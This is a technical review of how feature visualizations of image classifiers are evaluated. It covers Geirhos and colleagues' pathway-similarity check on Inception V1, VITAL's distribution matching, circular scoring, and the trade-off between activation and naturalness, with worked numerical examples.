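For brain data, the equivalent of another classifier is another person. Zhao and colleagues tested Vis-Lens images meant to raise or lower a region's activity by predicting their effect with two models, one fitted to the original person and one to a person held out from the procedure. Averaged over seven regions, the predicted increase was 0.87 standard deviations for the original person and 0.84 for the held-out person, and the predicted decrease was 0.53 and 0.48. Transfer was weakest in the visual word form area, a region involved in reading, where the predicted decrease was 0.279 for the original person and 0.089 for the held-out person.

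The effect had the same direction for both people in every region, which is evidence against a quirk of one person's fitted model. But the held-out person's responses to the new images were predicted, not measured in a scanner. Both people's models are built on the same kind of frozen image network, DINO, so an image that exploits a quirk of DINO could appear to transfer between brains.

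## Does the network process the image as it processes photographs?

Inception V1, the only network for which researchers have published a check, mostly processes optimized images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared its activations layer by layer. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, activations for an image optimized for a class were hardly more similar to those for photographs of that class than activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Recognition tests can't detect this difference because they use only the network's output, and two images can produce the same output through different intermediate activations.

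### A unit with two routes

Geirhos and colleagues first built a network in which this happens by design. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They also used the classifier described earlier that separates photographs from optimized images. Its output, E, is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. Three new units combine these signals:

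B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. On a photograph, E = 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During a search for an optimized image, E = 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. With k = 100, a feather photograph with F = 20 and D = 1 produces A = 20 through C, and an optimized image with F = 2 and D = 50 produces A = 50 through B. A visualization of A will therefore show a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

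When Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every output unit of Inception V1, the image optimized for each unit depicted a different unit's class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Training is unlikely to produce this exact circuit, but the example suggests a test for ordinary networks. If a network processes photographs and optimized images along different paths, the two kinds of image should activate different units between input and output.

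### From activations to a score

The check uses class logits because each logit corresponds to a known class. For each layer, the researcher records the activations caused by photographs of the class, photographs of other classes and images optimized for the class. Each image gives one list per layer, with a number for every channel at every position. The researcher then measures how similar pairs of lists are.

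Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank in the list and correlates the ranks. If no two activations in a list are equal, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the length of the lists and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of entry i. The result is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Geirhos and colleagues chose ranks because they wanted to know whether the same units are active, not whether the activations are proportional.

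In the imaginary cat classifier from the first section, the best cat photograph has activations of 10, 8 and 4 for whiskers, ears and fine stripes. The second photograph's activations, 9, 7 and 6, are in the same order, so ρ is 1. The stripe pattern, with 0, 0 and 60, has a ρ of −0.87 (tied activations share their average rank). But an image with activations of 1,000, 800 and 400 would also have a ρ of 1, so the check can't detect an image that activates the usual units a hundred times too strongly.

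A raw correlation is hard to interpret because some layers respond alike to almost any two images. Each layer therefore needs two baselines. Let w be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, d the average between photographs of different classes, and v the average between optimized images and photographs of their class. The pathway similarity is

S = (v − d) / (w − d)

A score of 1 means that the optimized image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and a score of 0 means that it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are. If v is 0.13, d is 0.10 and w is 0.40 in some layer, then S = (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.1, so the optimized image is a tenth of the way from the lower baseline to the upper one.

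The score becomes unstable when the baselines are close together. With the values above, an error of 0.01 in v changes S by 0.03. If w were 0.12 instead of 0.40, the same error would change S by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the baselines differ by less than 0.01, and averaged the curve over windows of seven layers to reduce noise. Each value on the smoothed curve therefore combines results from several layers.

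### The experiment on Inception V1

Inception V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest produces 802,816 activations per image. Computing one Spearman correlation over that many activations takes about a third of a second. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs across classes in every layer would take about 1,800 years.

They therefore drew 10 of the 1,000 classes at random and made 10 optimized images for each with the method of Olah and colleagues. They kept only photographs that the network classified correctly, since a misclassified photograph is a poor example of what the class unit responds to. Even then, they calculated only every tenth correlation between photographs of the same class, every hundredth between photographs of different classes, and every fifth between photographs and optimized images. A class has 50 validation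 photographs, so each layer's v uses at most 100 correlations between photographs and optimized images per class.

In many early and middle layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to optimized cat images as they were to photographs of flowers, aeroplanes or pizza. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from a photograph in low-level features such as edges and colours. But similarity remains low even in layers whose units, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects and other complex patterns.

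The rise in the last third is weaker evidence of natural processing than it may seem. The search raised a class logit directly, so the layers just before it have to respond in a way that favours the class. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that different activations in earlier layers can produce similar activations in a late layer. In the earlier example of a channel that adds whisker and stripe activations, a striped cat and a plain stripe pattern became nearly identical one layer later.

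The experiment covers ten classes, enough to show that the problem is not confined to one odd unit, but only one network and one visualization method. Geirhos and colleagues conclude more broadly that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images", though they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. More modestly, they recommend using optimized images to explore and form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods.

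### Is the image simply unfamiliar?

Geirhos and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis with cosine similarity and with Pearson correlation, which uses the activations themselves instead of their ranks. Cosine similarity is fast enough that they could calculate every comparison, so the result doesn't come from skipping most of them.

A reviewer suggested that the network may process any unfamiliar image in an unusual way, which would offer another explanation because optimized images are unlike anything in the training set. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated both baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. NINCO contains no ImageNet classes, so the network never learned to name any of the objects in it.

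Inside the network, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs of their class. The last few layers were an exception, as expected, because they specialize in telling ImageNet classes apart. If unfamiliarity alone disrupted processing, the NINCO photographs should have had little in common too. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an ordinary shift in the data can't explain why the network processes optimized images differently. Either the shift plays no role, or optimized images are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

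This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but NINCO is not a perfect comparison. The new baselines compare unfamiliar photographs with each other, and these share the same kinds of texture, lighting and background, whereas v compares an optimized image with photographs from a different source. A closer control would compare pictures that show the right class in the wrong style, such as line drawings of cats, with photographs of cats. If drawings that the network labels correctly also scored near 0, a low score would indicate unusual style as much as an unfaithful image. If they scored 0.6, the optimized images would look much worse.

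### What a score of zero means

The lower baseline raises a related problem, because even photographs of cats and photographs of aeroplanes have properties in common. Both tend to have smooth areas, natural colours and an object near the middle, which all contribute to d. An optimized image usually lacks these properties, so it can be less similar to photographs for a reason unrelated to its class.

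Measuring u, the average correlation between optimized images of a class and photographs of *other* classes, would separate the two effects. The difference v − u is the gain in correlation when the optimized images and photographs share a class, just as w − d is the gain between photographs. If u is 0.02 in the worked example, the gain is 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.11, compared with 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for photographs, so the ratio is 0.37 instead of 0.1. If u is 0.13, the gain is zero, and the optimized images match photographs of their own class no better than photographs of other classes in that layer.

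Geirhos and colleagues reported three comparisons, but not this one. Until someone reports it, a score near 0 shows only that the optimized image is no closer to its class than unrelated photographs are. The image may still activate some of the features that distinguish the class.

### Do similar activations mean the same pathway?

Geirhos and colleagues define a path as a part of the network that starts at the input and ends at the unit under study. In the simplest case, each unit in a layer is either on the path (1) or off it (0), and the correlation between two paths' lists of ones and zeros measures how much the paths overlap in that layer. A correlation of 0 means that they overlap only as much as expected by chance. For real images, Geirhos and colleagues use activations instead of ones and zeros.

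This replacement drops the connections. A highly active unit counts as much as any other, even if it has no influence on the target. Suppose a layer has 1,000 channels and the cat logit depends on ten of them. In one image those ten are the most active channels in the layer, and in another they are the least active, while the other 990 keep their order. The Spearman correlation is still 0.94, although all ten channels that affect the logit have moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Two images can also produce the same activations in those ten channels and different activations in most of the rest, which gives a low correlation even though the logit receives the same signal.

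Irrelevant activity is common in trained networks. Görgün and colleagues show a channel in ResNet50 that responds strongly to the background of an animal photograph but contributes nothing to a later neuron that detects ears, so their method can weight activations by relevance. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a similar problem in the convolutional classifier ResNet-101. For a picture of a Shetland sheepdog, selecting the most activated neurons led to a feature that isn't important for recognizing the breed. Its method instead looks for a small group of neurons that lets the network make nearly the same prediction.

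*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) defines a path that does include the connections. Its method starts at the unit for the predicted class and finds the smallest set of weights that supplies more than a chosen share of that unit's activation. It then repeats this step for the neurons at the other end of those weights, and so on back to the first layer. In the imaginary cat classifier, with the share set at 80%, the path for the best cat photograph contains whiskers and ears, which supply 18 of the logit's 20 points. The path for the stripe pattern contains only the stripe channel, so the two paths don't overlap.

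Paths of this kind differ between classes, which they must do to be a useful measure. *Ptolemy* (2020), which uses them to detect adversarial examples, set the share at 50% and merged the paths of many training images into one path per class. For ten random ImageNet classes in AlexNet, the average similarity between the paths of two classes was 36.2%, and the highest between any two of all 1,000 classes was 44%. In a ResNet18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the average was 61.2%. A researcher could therefore compare an optimized image's path with the path of its own class and with those of other classes, using baselines much like w and d.

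### Position and repetition

A convolutional layer records both whether a pattern occurs and where, and the check compares activations position by position. Moving a cat from the left of a photograph to the right therefore changes the correlation, even if the network recognizes the cat in the same way.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a layer has one channel for whiskers and one for wings, each with four positions. The reference photograph shows a cat on the far left, so the whisker channel has an activation of 9 at the first position and every other activation is 0. The last two columns of the table below give the Spearman correlation with this photograph, first for all eight activations and then for only the highest activation in each channel.

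| Image | Whisker channel | Wing channel | All positions | Highest per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same cat, one position to the right | 0, 9, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.14 | 1 |
| Aeroplane | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 9, 0, 0 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Whiskers everywhere | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 1 |

In a position-by-position comparison, the moved cat is no closer to the reference than the aeroplane is. The image with whiskers everywhere scores 0.38, rather than the 1 it would score with whiskers only where the photograph has them. This matters because optimized images often repeat a pattern across the whole picture, which Görgün and colleagues observe as many high activations within a channel. Repetition doesn't always lower the score, however. The repeated pattern scores higher than the moved cat because it overlaps with the cat wherever the cat sits.

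The rescaling removes some of the problem, since cats also appear in different places in different photographs, which lowers w. Some of the problem remains because photographers tend to put their subjects near the middle, and a search doesn't favor that position. Spearman, Pearson and cosine similarity all compare the same positions, so their agreement doesn't resolve this.

*Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (2024) gives an idea of how much position matters for real photographs. It compares ordinary similarity measures with versions whose scores stay the same when the positions in an activation map are rearranged. A good measure should give higher scores to pairs of images with similar class probabilities, so its scores should have a strong negative correlation with the difference between those probabilities. For cosine similarity in a ResNet18, the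 correlation was −0.279 with positions fixed and −0.328 with positions ignored. Ignoring position gave a stronger negative correlation in five of six such comparisons for that network. The gains were mostly modest, so position probably distorts the comparison without making it meaningless.

Geirhos and colleagues describe only comparisons of full activation lists, which include every position. Anyone repeating the check could also report the score using a single value per channel. If that score stayed near 0, neither the object's location nor repetition could explain the result.

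### Testing the route by blocking it

Even if the activations matched perfectly, the output might not depend on them in the same way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) discusses this problem for attribution methods, which mark the parts of an image that matter to a prediction. A network may recover its original prediction for an altered image by a different internal route, which the paper calls pathway rerouting. The paper uses the distance and cosine similarity between activations as evidence that the internal state has kept its structure, but argues that only an intervention can show that the prediction depends on the same units.

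To test whether optimized images and photographs raise the cat logit through the same channels, a researcher can set the channels that contribute most on photographs to zero and run both kinds of image again. In the imaginary classifier, switching off the whisker and ear channels lowers the logit of the best cat photograph from 20 to 2. The logit of the stripe pattern stays at 30, so it didn't depend on those channels. If both logits had fallen sharply, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared route than a high correlation. To rule out general damage to the network, the researcher should also switch off an equal number of other channels and check that the logits stay mostly unchanged.

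*Beyond Output Faithfulness* also reports that in the early layers of a ResNet50, activation differences between attribution methods fall within a narrow range, which can hide real differences between the methods. Pathway similarity has the same weakness wherever w and d are close.

### Passing the check without being faithful

A high score is not sufficient for trusting an optimized image. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined training set in which all cows stand on grass. Suppose a unit responds to the grass and not to the cow, and its optimized image shows a realistic cow on grass. The image gets a high score because it activates the cow units and the grass units just as the photographs do, but a person looking at it would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

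The check fails here because it measures whether the whole image produces natural activations, while a faithful picture of this unit would contain only the grass. A picture of plain grass might even score lower than the cow picture, because it would leave inactive all the cow units that the photographs activate. Requiring a high score is therefore reasonable if the researcher wants the image to show everything that typically happens when the network sees a cow, but not if they want it to show only the one feature that drives the unit.

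Geirhos and colleagues note that the photographs that activate a unit most would pass this test by definition, since they are natural images. But they add that someone could build a network in which these photographs are misleading too.

### Repetitions of the check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) appears to be the only later work to reuse the check, and it too used class logits of Inception V1. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and maximizes

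s(x) − λ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x₀)‖

where f_ℓ(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. The second term penalizes the image for moving away from the photograph in that layer. The result, called an accentuation, looks like the original photograph with the target feature exaggerated.

The study took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes and accentuated each toward its own class using five values of λ. It measured Pearson correlation with other photographs of the class, excluding the one each accentuation started from. Conventional feature visualizations again had low correlations, which extends the original finding to more classes. On average, accentuations correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs correlated with each other. The paper calls such images "super-natural".

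An image can score above 1 because it exaggerates what its class has in common, even if the network doesn't process it more naturally than a photograph. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part shared by the whole class and an individual part, and that the two parts are independent and vary equally. Two photographs of the same class then have a correlation of 0.5. Doubling the shared part in one of them raises the correlation to 2/√10 = 0.63. If photographs of different classes have a correlation of 0, the altered image has a score S of 0.63 / 0.5 = 1.26.

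Accentuations also have a large advantage because they start from a photograph. An unaltered photograph would score about 1, so the method only has to preserve that score, and the penalty helps by keeping early-layer activations close to their starting values. With λ set to 0, which removes the penalty, the network processed the images less like photographs and more like conventional visualizations. Unconstrained optimization therefore seems to disrupt natural processing even when it starts from a photograph. Very strong regularization gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, and intermediate values worked best.

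*Feature Accentuation* also warns that viewers may mistake a feature added by the method for one the network detected in the original image. When the researchers accentuated a picture of an iguana toward "school bus", a class whose logit the picture strongly lowered, the result acquired features of a bus, although the network had found nothing like a bus in the original. To prevent this confusion, the paper recommends adding a map of the regions that contributed to the response.

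No published test seems to exist for vision transformers, for hidden units, or for images made from noise with MACO, VITAL or a diffusion model. This gap is significant because most of these methods came with claims of greater realism or better recognition, and neither guarantees that the network processes the images as it processes natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a new visualization method run the test. Görgün and colleagues published VITAL a year after that advice appeared in print, and evaluated it mainly with classification accuracy, FID, CLIP and user studies.

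The check should extend easily to transformers, because they also produce a list of activations in every layer, with one entry per dimension for each image patch. The problem of position would remain. A hidden unit has no class, so the photographs that activate it most could replace the class photographs, with random photographs as the lower baseline. But if a unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, w would be low because its top photographs have little in common. An optimized image of a cat face could accurately show half of what the unit responds to and still get a score that is hard to interpret, unless the researcher first separates the two groups of photographs.

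## What happens when images are optimized to match natural activations?

Images optimized to match natural activations score much better, but the matching itself almost guarantees some of those scores. VITAL, the clearest example, adjusts an image until the activations inside the network are distributed roughly as they are for real photographs, instead of trying to maximize the target unit's activation. Görgün and colleagues expected this to discourage repetition, because a pattern that fills the whole picture produces many more high activations in a channel than most photographs do.

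VITAL takes the distribution to match from a set of reference photographs. For a class logit, it uses 50 random photographs with that label. For a hidden unit, it cuts the training photographs into patches and keeps the 50 patches that activate the unit most, taking no more than one from each photograph.

### Sort-matching

VITAL's measure of mismatch comes from style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. In *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied an older algorithm called sort-matching to network activations. The method sorts a channel's activations for both images, pairs them by rank and penalizes the difference within each pair.

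Suppose a channel has four positions. Its activations are 6, 1, 3 and 2 on the optimized image, and 0, 8, 0 and 4 on a photograph.

| Rank | Optimized image | Photograph | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Highest | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The average squared difference is 10 / 4 = 2.5, whereas comparing the activations position by position would have given 24.5. Gradient steps then push the optimized image's activations toward 8, 0, 4 and 0, where the loss is zero. The optimized image's strongest activation is still at the first position, while the photograph's is at the second. The loss doesn't depend on position, so rearranging the photograph's four activations would not change it.

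With several references, VITAL sorts the activations of each one and averages the lists rank by rank:

L = (1/P) Σᵢ (z₍ᵢ₎ − z̄₍ᵢ₎)²

Here P is the number of positions, z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest activation on the optimized image, and z̄₍ᵢ₎ is the average of the i-th lowest activations on the references. VITAL averages this loss over channels, sums it over several layers, and adds two small penalties that smooth the pixels. The list of averages need not resemble the activations from any one photograph. For example, the lists 0, 0, 0, 8 and 4, 4, 4, 4 average to 2, 2, 2, 6.

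Matching only the mean and variance, as DeepInversion does, is less strict than sort-matching. The lists 2, 2, 2, 6 and 0, 4, 4, 4 both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3, but the pattern is strongest at one position in the first list and at three in the second. Sort-matching gives this pair a loss of 4. Mean and variance would be enough if activations followed a bell curve, but Zhang and colleagues show that they often don't.

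Sort-matching also ignores whether channels are active at the same positions, because it sorts each channel separately. Suppose an "eye" channel and a "fur" channel both have activations of 8, 0, 4 and 0 at four positions in a photograph. If the optimized image has 8, 0, 4 and 0 for eyes and 0, 8, 0 and 4 for fur, both channels match perfectly, although they are never active at the same position. A later channel that computes max(0, eye + fur − 8) would have activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 on the photograph but only zeros on the optimized image. Also matching later layers can therefore restore some of the lost structure.

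The layer ablation fits this account. When Görgün and colleagues matched only early layers of ResNet50, the images mainly had the right colours and textures. Matching deeper layers added shape and more high-frequency noise. Matching the first and last blocks together gave good images, but the final method uses all five blocks. Other networks needed different weights, from 100 for the last block of DenseNet121 to 0.1 for the last block of ViT-L-32. Görgün and colleagues support their choice of layers with example images and do not give scores for each combination.

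The optimized images are still missing some structure. The supplement attributes the loss of local detail in images of a Persian cat and a husky to distribution matching, and the conference slides by Görgün and colleagues add that images of non-rigid objects in particular can lack spatial coherence.

### Relevance weighting

Photographs that activate a beak detector usually show other things too. If many of them show birds on grass, matching all activations would copy the grass into the optimized image. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the target unit, and matches the products.

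The estimates come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts with the target unit's activation and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to what each one supplied. It then divides each of those shares in the same way, layer by layer. In its basic form, the relevance of unit i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the unit's activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to unit j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from complications such as bias terms. In an imaginary beak detector with three inputs, the calculation looks like this:

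| Channel | Activation | Weight | Relevance | Activation × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked edge | 4 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Grass | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector's activation is 8 + 2 = 10. Grass is the most active channel but has no relevance, so the product of its relevance and activation is 0. Relevance already includes the activation as a factor, so multiplying by the activation again emphasizes strong contributions. The hooked edge contributes four times as much as yellow, but its product is eight times as large.

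The weighting neither rewards nor penalizes grass, because the product is 0 however much grass the optimized image contains. VITAL also applies a transparency map, which hides the parts of the image that had little effect on the loss during optimization. A clean background in the final image may therefore come from the map.

Görgün and colleagues also tried relevance weighting on class logits. In the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighting kept mainly the cap and the colour of the spores and removed the stem. They describe a trade-off in which weighted images are more faithful to the model's reasoning but harder to read. Their main class images are unweighted, so the high scores belong to the version they consider less faithful.

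The relevance method ablation replaces LRP with Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backward through the network. It covers class logits, hidden units and directions in ResNet50, but the comparison is again visual. Nobody has measured how much the choice of relevance method changes what a VITAL image shows.

### How the references shape the image

Görgün and colleagues report numerical results for their ablation on reference photographs. They varied the number of photographs per ResNet50 class, switched to photographs from the test set, and added photographs from outside the class.

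| References | Recognized by ResNet50 (%) | Recognized by CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 training photographs | 99.47 | 57.60 |
| 10 training photographs | 99.83 | 62.37 |
| 20 training photographs | 99.87 | 62.90 |
| 50 training photographs | 99.90 | 66.62 |
| 100 training photographs | 99.77 | 65.67 |
| Test photographs | 99.27 | 61.63 |
| 5 wrong photographs added | 99.97 | 61.03 |
| 10 wrong photographs added | 99.83 | 56.20 |
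| 20 wrong photographs added | 99.93 | 47.30 |

CLIP recognition stops improving at about 50 reference photographs. It falls by 19 points when 20 of them are wrong, but ResNet50's accuracy hardly changes.

The way ResNet50 computes its logits suggests why. It averages each channel of the last block over all positions, and each logit is a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a perfect sort-match would give the optimized image the same mean features as its references. Its logit for each class would then equal the references' average logit for that class. If most of the references are correctly classified cats, "cat" will almost always have the highest average, and 20 photographs from assorted other classes are unlikely to change that. Real matches are imperfect, but high accuracy on the source model is still largely a consequence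 of this averaging.

The same calculation would explain why VITAL images fell in the centres of the dog-breed clusters in the t-SNE plot. It also shows that the mean of 5 random photographs varies about ten times as much between draws as the mean of 50, which supports the earlier guess that FID improves with fewer references because the images become more varied.

For ordinary feature visualization, Zhou and colleagues point out that maximizing s(x) − λR(x) finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

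exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The result therefore depends on the regularizer as well as on what activates the unit. They list VITAL among these methods, although their experiments test only MACO. For class logits, VITAL is a more extreme case because its loss has no s(x) term, so swapping the output weights in the earlier cat and lorry example wouldn't change its images.

### When a score repeats the objective

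A score is circular if the optimization already enforces what the score measures. A good score then shows that the optimizer worked, but isn't separate evidence that the image is natural or faithful.

The simplest case is checking MACO images by their frequency spectrum, because MACO fixes the magnitudes that this check measures. Distances between network features test MACO less directly. Removing excess high-frequency energy probably makes an image's features more natural, but MACO doesn't optimize them to be close to the features of photographs.

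VITAL's feature distances are more circular because FID on ResNet50 compares the means and covariances of the same averaged features that sort-matching pushes toward the references. The means should therefore agree closely, although the loss does not push the images to be as varied as photographs.

DeepInversion is circular in a similar way. Its penalty, as Yin and colleagues define it, is

Σₗ ‖μₗ(batch) − μₗ(training)‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(batch) − σ²ₗ(training)‖

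where μₗ and σ²ₗ are the means and variances of the channels in layer l. The penalty applies to a whole batch of images, and the training values describe all classes together. In a large batch, a cat and a lorry can each supply part of the required mixture. A single image has to supply the whole mixture alone, so a cat picture gets a better score if it also contains some of everything else. This may be why CLIP recognition falls from 29.90% to 4.73% when Görgün and colleagues make DeepInversion images one at a time instead of in batches of 64. ResNet50 recognizes 100% of the images either way.

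### Tests that stay independent

**Unmatched layers.** A researcher can leave some layers out of the optimization and compare activations there. In the example with eyes and fur, the two matched channels looked perfect, but the mismatch appeared in the next layer. The researcher should choose the layers in advance and avoid any so close to a matched layer that they carry nearly the same information. Reporting one value per channel avoids the problem of position in the pathway similarity check, but it would be circular for VITAL in matched layers, because sort-matching fixes both the average and the highest activation. Comparing activations position by position would not be circular in the same way.

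VITAL's lead in FID shrinks but doesn't disappear when FID is computed with features from a network its images weren't optimized to match. Results on another model depend heavily on how independent that model is, as DeepInversion shows. Yin and colleagues tested DeepInversion images made with ResNet-50 on four other ImageNet classifiers, which recognized between 80.1% (VGG-11) and 94.4% (ResNet-18) of them. In the VITAL paper, CLIP, which learned from different data, recognized only 29.90% of DeepInversion's ResNet50 images. The two experiments used different settings, but the contrast suggests that agreement among ImageNet classifiers is a fairly weak test.

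Yin and colleagues also used DeepInversion images to train a new network to imitate the original one. After 90 passes through 140,000 images, the new network was 68.0% accurate on real photographs, compared with 77.26% for the original, so the images must contain information that carries over to photographs. However, training on 127,000 photographs from a different dataset, MS COCO, gave 72.3% accuracy. This needed no labels because the new network learned from the original's outputs. Images therefore don't have to depict the ImageNet classes well to work for this task.

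Measuring distances to held-out photographs instead of the 50 references guards against copying the peculiarities of those 50, but the statistic itself is still circular. Two random sets of 50 cat photographs have similar mean features, so an image matched to one set will also be close to the mean of the other.

For hidden units, comparing relevance scores would be circular because VITAL optimizes images to match those scores. Switching off channels, as described in the previous section, would avoid this problem.

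Researchers can also test the method by changing the network and making the image again. *Feature Accentuation* replaced the weights of more and more layers with random numbers and repeated its search for four bird classes on a photograph of a junco. The added features soon stopped resembling the intended birds, which shows that the images depend on what the network has learned. With many random layers, the method stopped changing the photograph. Görgün and colleagues report no such test for VITAL, though it would show how much of an image comes from the references.

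VITAL would probably show feathers instead of a doughnut for the feather unit that Geirhos and colleagues rewired, because it matches the activations of feather photographs in layers before the added circuit. But it would avoid the doughnut only because it doesn't use the unit.

### Starting from a photograph

Unlike VITAL, the feature accentuation method from the previous section still raises the unit's activation as it exaggerates a feature in an existing photograph. It penalizes changes to early activations rather than to pixels, because pixel distance is a poor guide to visible change. Suppose one patch has four pixels with a brightness of 4 and another has four with a brightness of 6. These plain patches are 4 apart in pixel distance, but a striped patch of 4, 6, 4 and 6 is only 2.8 from each, even though it is the only one with a pattern. In *Feature Accentuation*, a pixel penalty produced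 faint patterns across the whole background, while a penalty on early activations, which respond strongly to edges, kept the changes closer to the relevant object.

The paper reports that its images excite units "through the same circuits as natural images". Its "circuit similarity" is the correlation between activations described in the previous section. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them, but the experiment didn't examine the connections.

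The experiment used λ values of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each photograph, which gave 8,755 accentuated images. Each search ran for 100 steps and averaged 16 randomly cropped and noisy versions of the image at every step. The researchers then averaged the correlations within each class and plotted them against depth in the network. For the main curves, they grouped the layers into ten bins and smoothed the results. A second plot shows the difference from natural photographs for each layer, with a band for the variation among the 50 classes. The paper gives no table of correlations, so no single number accompanies its claim that accentuated images are "super-natural".

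Starting from a photograph of the right class also makes this test partly circular. Comparing the image only with other photographs doesn't remove the problem, because the image keeps much of what its starting photograph shares with the class. Moving the penalty from mixed3a, the early layer used in the main test, to other layers changed the correlations only slightly, so the result doesn't depend on that layer. A stronger control would accentuate cat photographs toward "lorry" and check whether their activations become more like those of real lorries, because that similarity couldn't come from the starting photographs.

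Two images can have similar activations but excite the beak detector through different connections. The detector's inputs are 4, 2 and 20 on the photograph, which give an activation of 10. A second image with inputs of 0, 10 and 20 gives the same activation, entirely through the yellow channel. The activations of the two images have a correlation of 0.81, mostly because both contain a lot of grass, but their contributions to the detector (8, 2, 0 and 0, 10, 0) have a correlation of −0.28. *Feature Accentuation* therefore gives good evidence that activations stay close to natural ones when a search starts from a photograph, but it does not show whether the same connections produce the response.

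## How can strong activation be weighed against naturalness when a unit has no class label?

Researchers can measure activation and naturalness at several settings, because a change that raises activation often makes the image less natural. Fel and colleagues found this trade-off when they removed parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT. During the search, MACO crops the image at random and adds noise before each step. A transparency map then hides the regions that mattered least. Each MACO version in the table below also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

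| Version | Logit | FID | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 | 571.68 |
| MACO without transparency | 5.05 | 208.1 | 617.9 |
| … and without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 | 680.1 |
| … and without noise | 11.7 | 324.5 | 707.3 |
| Fourier | 3.22 | 259.0 | 673.3 |
| Fourier without random changes | 12.4 | 312.5 | 735.9 |

Dropping the crops and the noise raises the logit from 5.05 to 11.7 but worsens FID from 208.1 to 324.5. The crops and noise suppress patterns that raise the logit only in one exact arrangement of pixels, and these patterns probably account for much of the gain.

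A naturalness score is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the activation. When both methods use their random changes, MACO beats Fourier on logit, FID and plausibility. Without those changes, Fourier has the higher logit and the lower FID, and MACO leads only on plausibility. MACO's main idea, fixing the Fourier magnitudes, is thus not enough by itself to produce its lead in FID. If one version has the higher logit and another the lower FID, ranking them requires deciding how to weigh naturalness against activation. Comparing methods at the same activation avoids that decision.

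### Measures for units without a label

Fel and colleagues point out that their three scores apply only to logits. The plausibility score needs photographs of the intended class, and the transferability score needs other classifiers that have the same class. A channel in the middle of a network has no class, so neither score can be computed for it. FID against all of ImageNet can still be computed, but it doesn't depend on which unit the images were optimized for.

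Without a class label, a researcher could use the natural images that activate the unit most as a reference set. For VITAL, Görgün and colleagues select 50 such patches, each 64 by 64 pixels, ranked by the unit's average activation over all positions. The researcher could then measure the distance from an optimized image to these patches and compare it with the distance from other highly ranked patches to the same set.

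Such a set can mix unrelated things, which makes distances to it hard to interpret. Görgün and colleagues show a ResNet50 channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another that responds to both mattresses and race cars. To separate the meanings, they cluster 1,000 patches with k-means and make an image for each cluster.

The top-ranked photographs can also be unrepresentative. Zhou and colleagues generated images at increasing activations for one feature of DINOv3. At low activations, the images showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. At high activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball, but the surroundings varied more. A reference set of only the most activating photographs might therefore leave out the court-like surfaces.

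Görgün and colleagues also report two measures from CoSy, a method for evaluating textual explanations of neurons. Both compare the unit's activations on optimized images with its activations on control images. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random optimized image activates the unit more than a random control image does. MAD, the mean activation difference, compares the two averages. For example, if the control images give activations of 10, 12 and 14, and the optimized images give 11 and 20, the optimized image activates the unit more in four of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.67. The averages differ by 15.5 − 12 = 3.5. If the 20 were 200, AUC would stay the same, but the difference between the averages would grow to 93.5.

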